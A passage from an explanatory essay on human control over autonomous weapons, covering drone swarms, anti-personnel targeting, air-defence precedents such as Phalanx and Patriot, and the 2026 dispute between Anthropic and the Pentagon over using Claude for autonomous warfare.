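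Some armed forces and companies still require a person to make a choice before an attack. Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025. Just Security reports that operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, and that the drones could continue after losing the signal. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack. Both arrangements are closer to engagement approval than to a crew's supervision of Phalanx, even though the drones could do more by themselves.

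#### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate, often under one operator. Suppose 50 drones are searching for enemy vehicles and each finds a possible target every five minutes. The operator then has an average of six seconds to assess each possible target. The drones probably run the same software, so if it mistakes a certain farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, all 50 may make that mistake.

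A human decision can also become outdated before the weapon reaches its target. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the original order still applies to a lone tank that may not have belonged to the formation. This problem hardly arises in defence against rockets, because the interception usually follows the decision within seconds.

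Switching off a swarm requires contact with every drone in it. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. The Coast Guard had to rescue the captain. No one was firing weapons or trying to jam the controls. Hehir campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the incident is still a reason to be cautious about relying on an off switch.

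A swarm that defends a base against other drones would meet more of the conditions than one that hunts vehicles. The Pentagon plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command that would reach its first level of readiness by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers. Approving every attack becomes harder as each operator controls more drones, and a rushed schedule leaves less time for tests, though the mission does not commit the command to firing without approval.

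#### Weapons aimed at people

Fighters have no feature like a rocket's arc that identifies them. Civilians may carry guns, and fighters may wear ordinary clothes. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them fighters, the classifier described earlier would flag 99 fighters and 99 civilians.

People can also stop being lawful targets without looking very different. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded may still be in uniform, with a weapon close by. Hehir argues that pattern-detecting software cannot recognise surrender or understand the context. Software may improve, but Hehir points out that a system able to pick out individuals reliably would also be useful to governments and terrorists who wanted to assassinate people.

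The best setting for this kind of supervision would be a fenced strip between two armies. Civilians never go there, a high proportion of the people who enter may be attackers, and waiting is dangerous because an attack could overrun the guards. But the few people who cross for other reasons, such as defectors, are among those it is most important to spare, and a weapon could seldom be tested on realistic examples of them.

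Requiring human approval would not be enough by itself. Hehir writes that operators in Gaza spent only seconds checking targets that an AI system had recommended. That is a reason to require more time and better information for attacks on people.

### Two uses of the precedent

People draw opposite lessons from the long service of automated air defences. Some conclude that autonomy in weapons can be acceptable. Navies have used Phalanx since 1980, and even some campaigners who want to ban many autonomous weapons accept it. Anyone who thinks a computer must never choose a target has to object to Phalanx too, or explain why it is different.

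This argument works against a blanket objection, but it does not show that a new weapon will be safe. Years in service can also overstate experience with the automatic mode, because crews may leave it off for months. Patriot had been in service for 19 years before the shoot-downs of 2003.

Horowitz makes a more careful version of the argument in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He says US law and policy require human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. That requirement keeps somebody answerable, but a commander also needs to know whether the weapon can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

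Bode and Watts draw the opposite lesson, arguing that air defence has made a gradual loss of human control seem normal. The Army's reversal on Patriot's automatic mode and the Pentagon's wider exemption of 2023 give their argument some support. But accepting an automatic gun on a warship does not commit anyone to accepting a weapon that seeks out people. Control erodes when officials cite the gun as a precedent without considering that it operates in empty sea.

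Legislators could try to keep air defence a special case, rather than a model for other weapons, by writing the exception into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defences would be exempt. But five seconds is very little time. In 2018, officers had that long to decide, and their batteries still launched at machine-gun fire.

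### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, missile defence became an example in a public argument over fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had asked in late 2025 to use Claude, a large language model made by the US company Anthropic, for "all lawful uses". A large language model is a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can write, analyse information and carry out tasks. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

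On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a risk to the military supply chain. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal judge in California ruled in August that the measures in her case were mostly unlawful, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation in September by two votes to one. The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic was challenging the September ruling in mid-November. The cases are about whether the government could exclude the company, so they do not settle when a weapon may fire by itself.

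#### Was missile defence one of the examples?

On the March podcast, Michael used missile defence as an example. He said he had asked Anthropic about a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond. He thought automatic fire would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against an attacking missile. By his account, Anthropic offered exceptions for that case and for a drone swarm, but he rejected the approach because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years.

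The two sides disagree about what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said when Michael first raised the subject. A defence official claimed in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei suggested the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and told Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that every version of the contract language the company proposed would have allowed missile defence.

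The documents signed by the people involved settle less than the press reports suggest:

- In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, he did not mention missile defence. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to run them.
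- In a court declaration in March, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" for an exception. The passage quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) does not name missile defence.
- In Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company wrote that it had not trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. Missile defence appears in a footnote, in the headline of a news report that says Anthropic would allow it.

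There is good evidence that Michael raised missile defence and that Anthropic was willing to permit it in some form. Michael's podcast account supports the second point. The two sides still give conflicting accounts of whether the company ever wanted a telephone call during an attack, and the question remains unresolved. The California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

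#### Do the conditions hold?

Michael's missile example resembles Safeguard's original task. The target is in space, few harmless objects are nearby, and failure could be catastrophic. The example is a good argument for automatic missile defence, but it gives little support for permitting every lawful autonomous weapon, because a weapon searching a city for vehicles meets hardly any of these conditions.

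The Pentagon's directive makes a kind of distinction between defensive and offensive use when it exempts local defence against urgent attacks from senior review. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports that Michael wrote in an email to Amodei that there is "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". He has a point about equipment, since an Aegis ship can both defend and attack. But the directive's exemption depends on how the armed forces use a weapon, and the terms of a contract could too.

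Anthropic's position has a gap too. If its models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, they might also have been too unreliable to run a missile defence. The company could answer that, compared with autonomous weapons, firing by mistake in space does less harm and failing to fire does more. That would justify accepting a less reliable tool, but engineers would still have to measure its reliability.

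Claude would be harder to test than Phalanx's rule about speed and course. Anthropic acknowledged in its complaint that the same model can give two different answers to the same request. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might distinguish warheads from decoys and choose which weapon to use. A smaller program built only for that work might be easier to check than a general language model. Amodei was judging the models of February 2026, so later models would need their own tests.

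Anthropic would have had difficulty enforcing conditions written into a contract. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to stop a forbidden use. Only the Pentagon could have checked whether a weapon operated in a bounded area, encountered few objects that resembled its targets, and had a working off switch.
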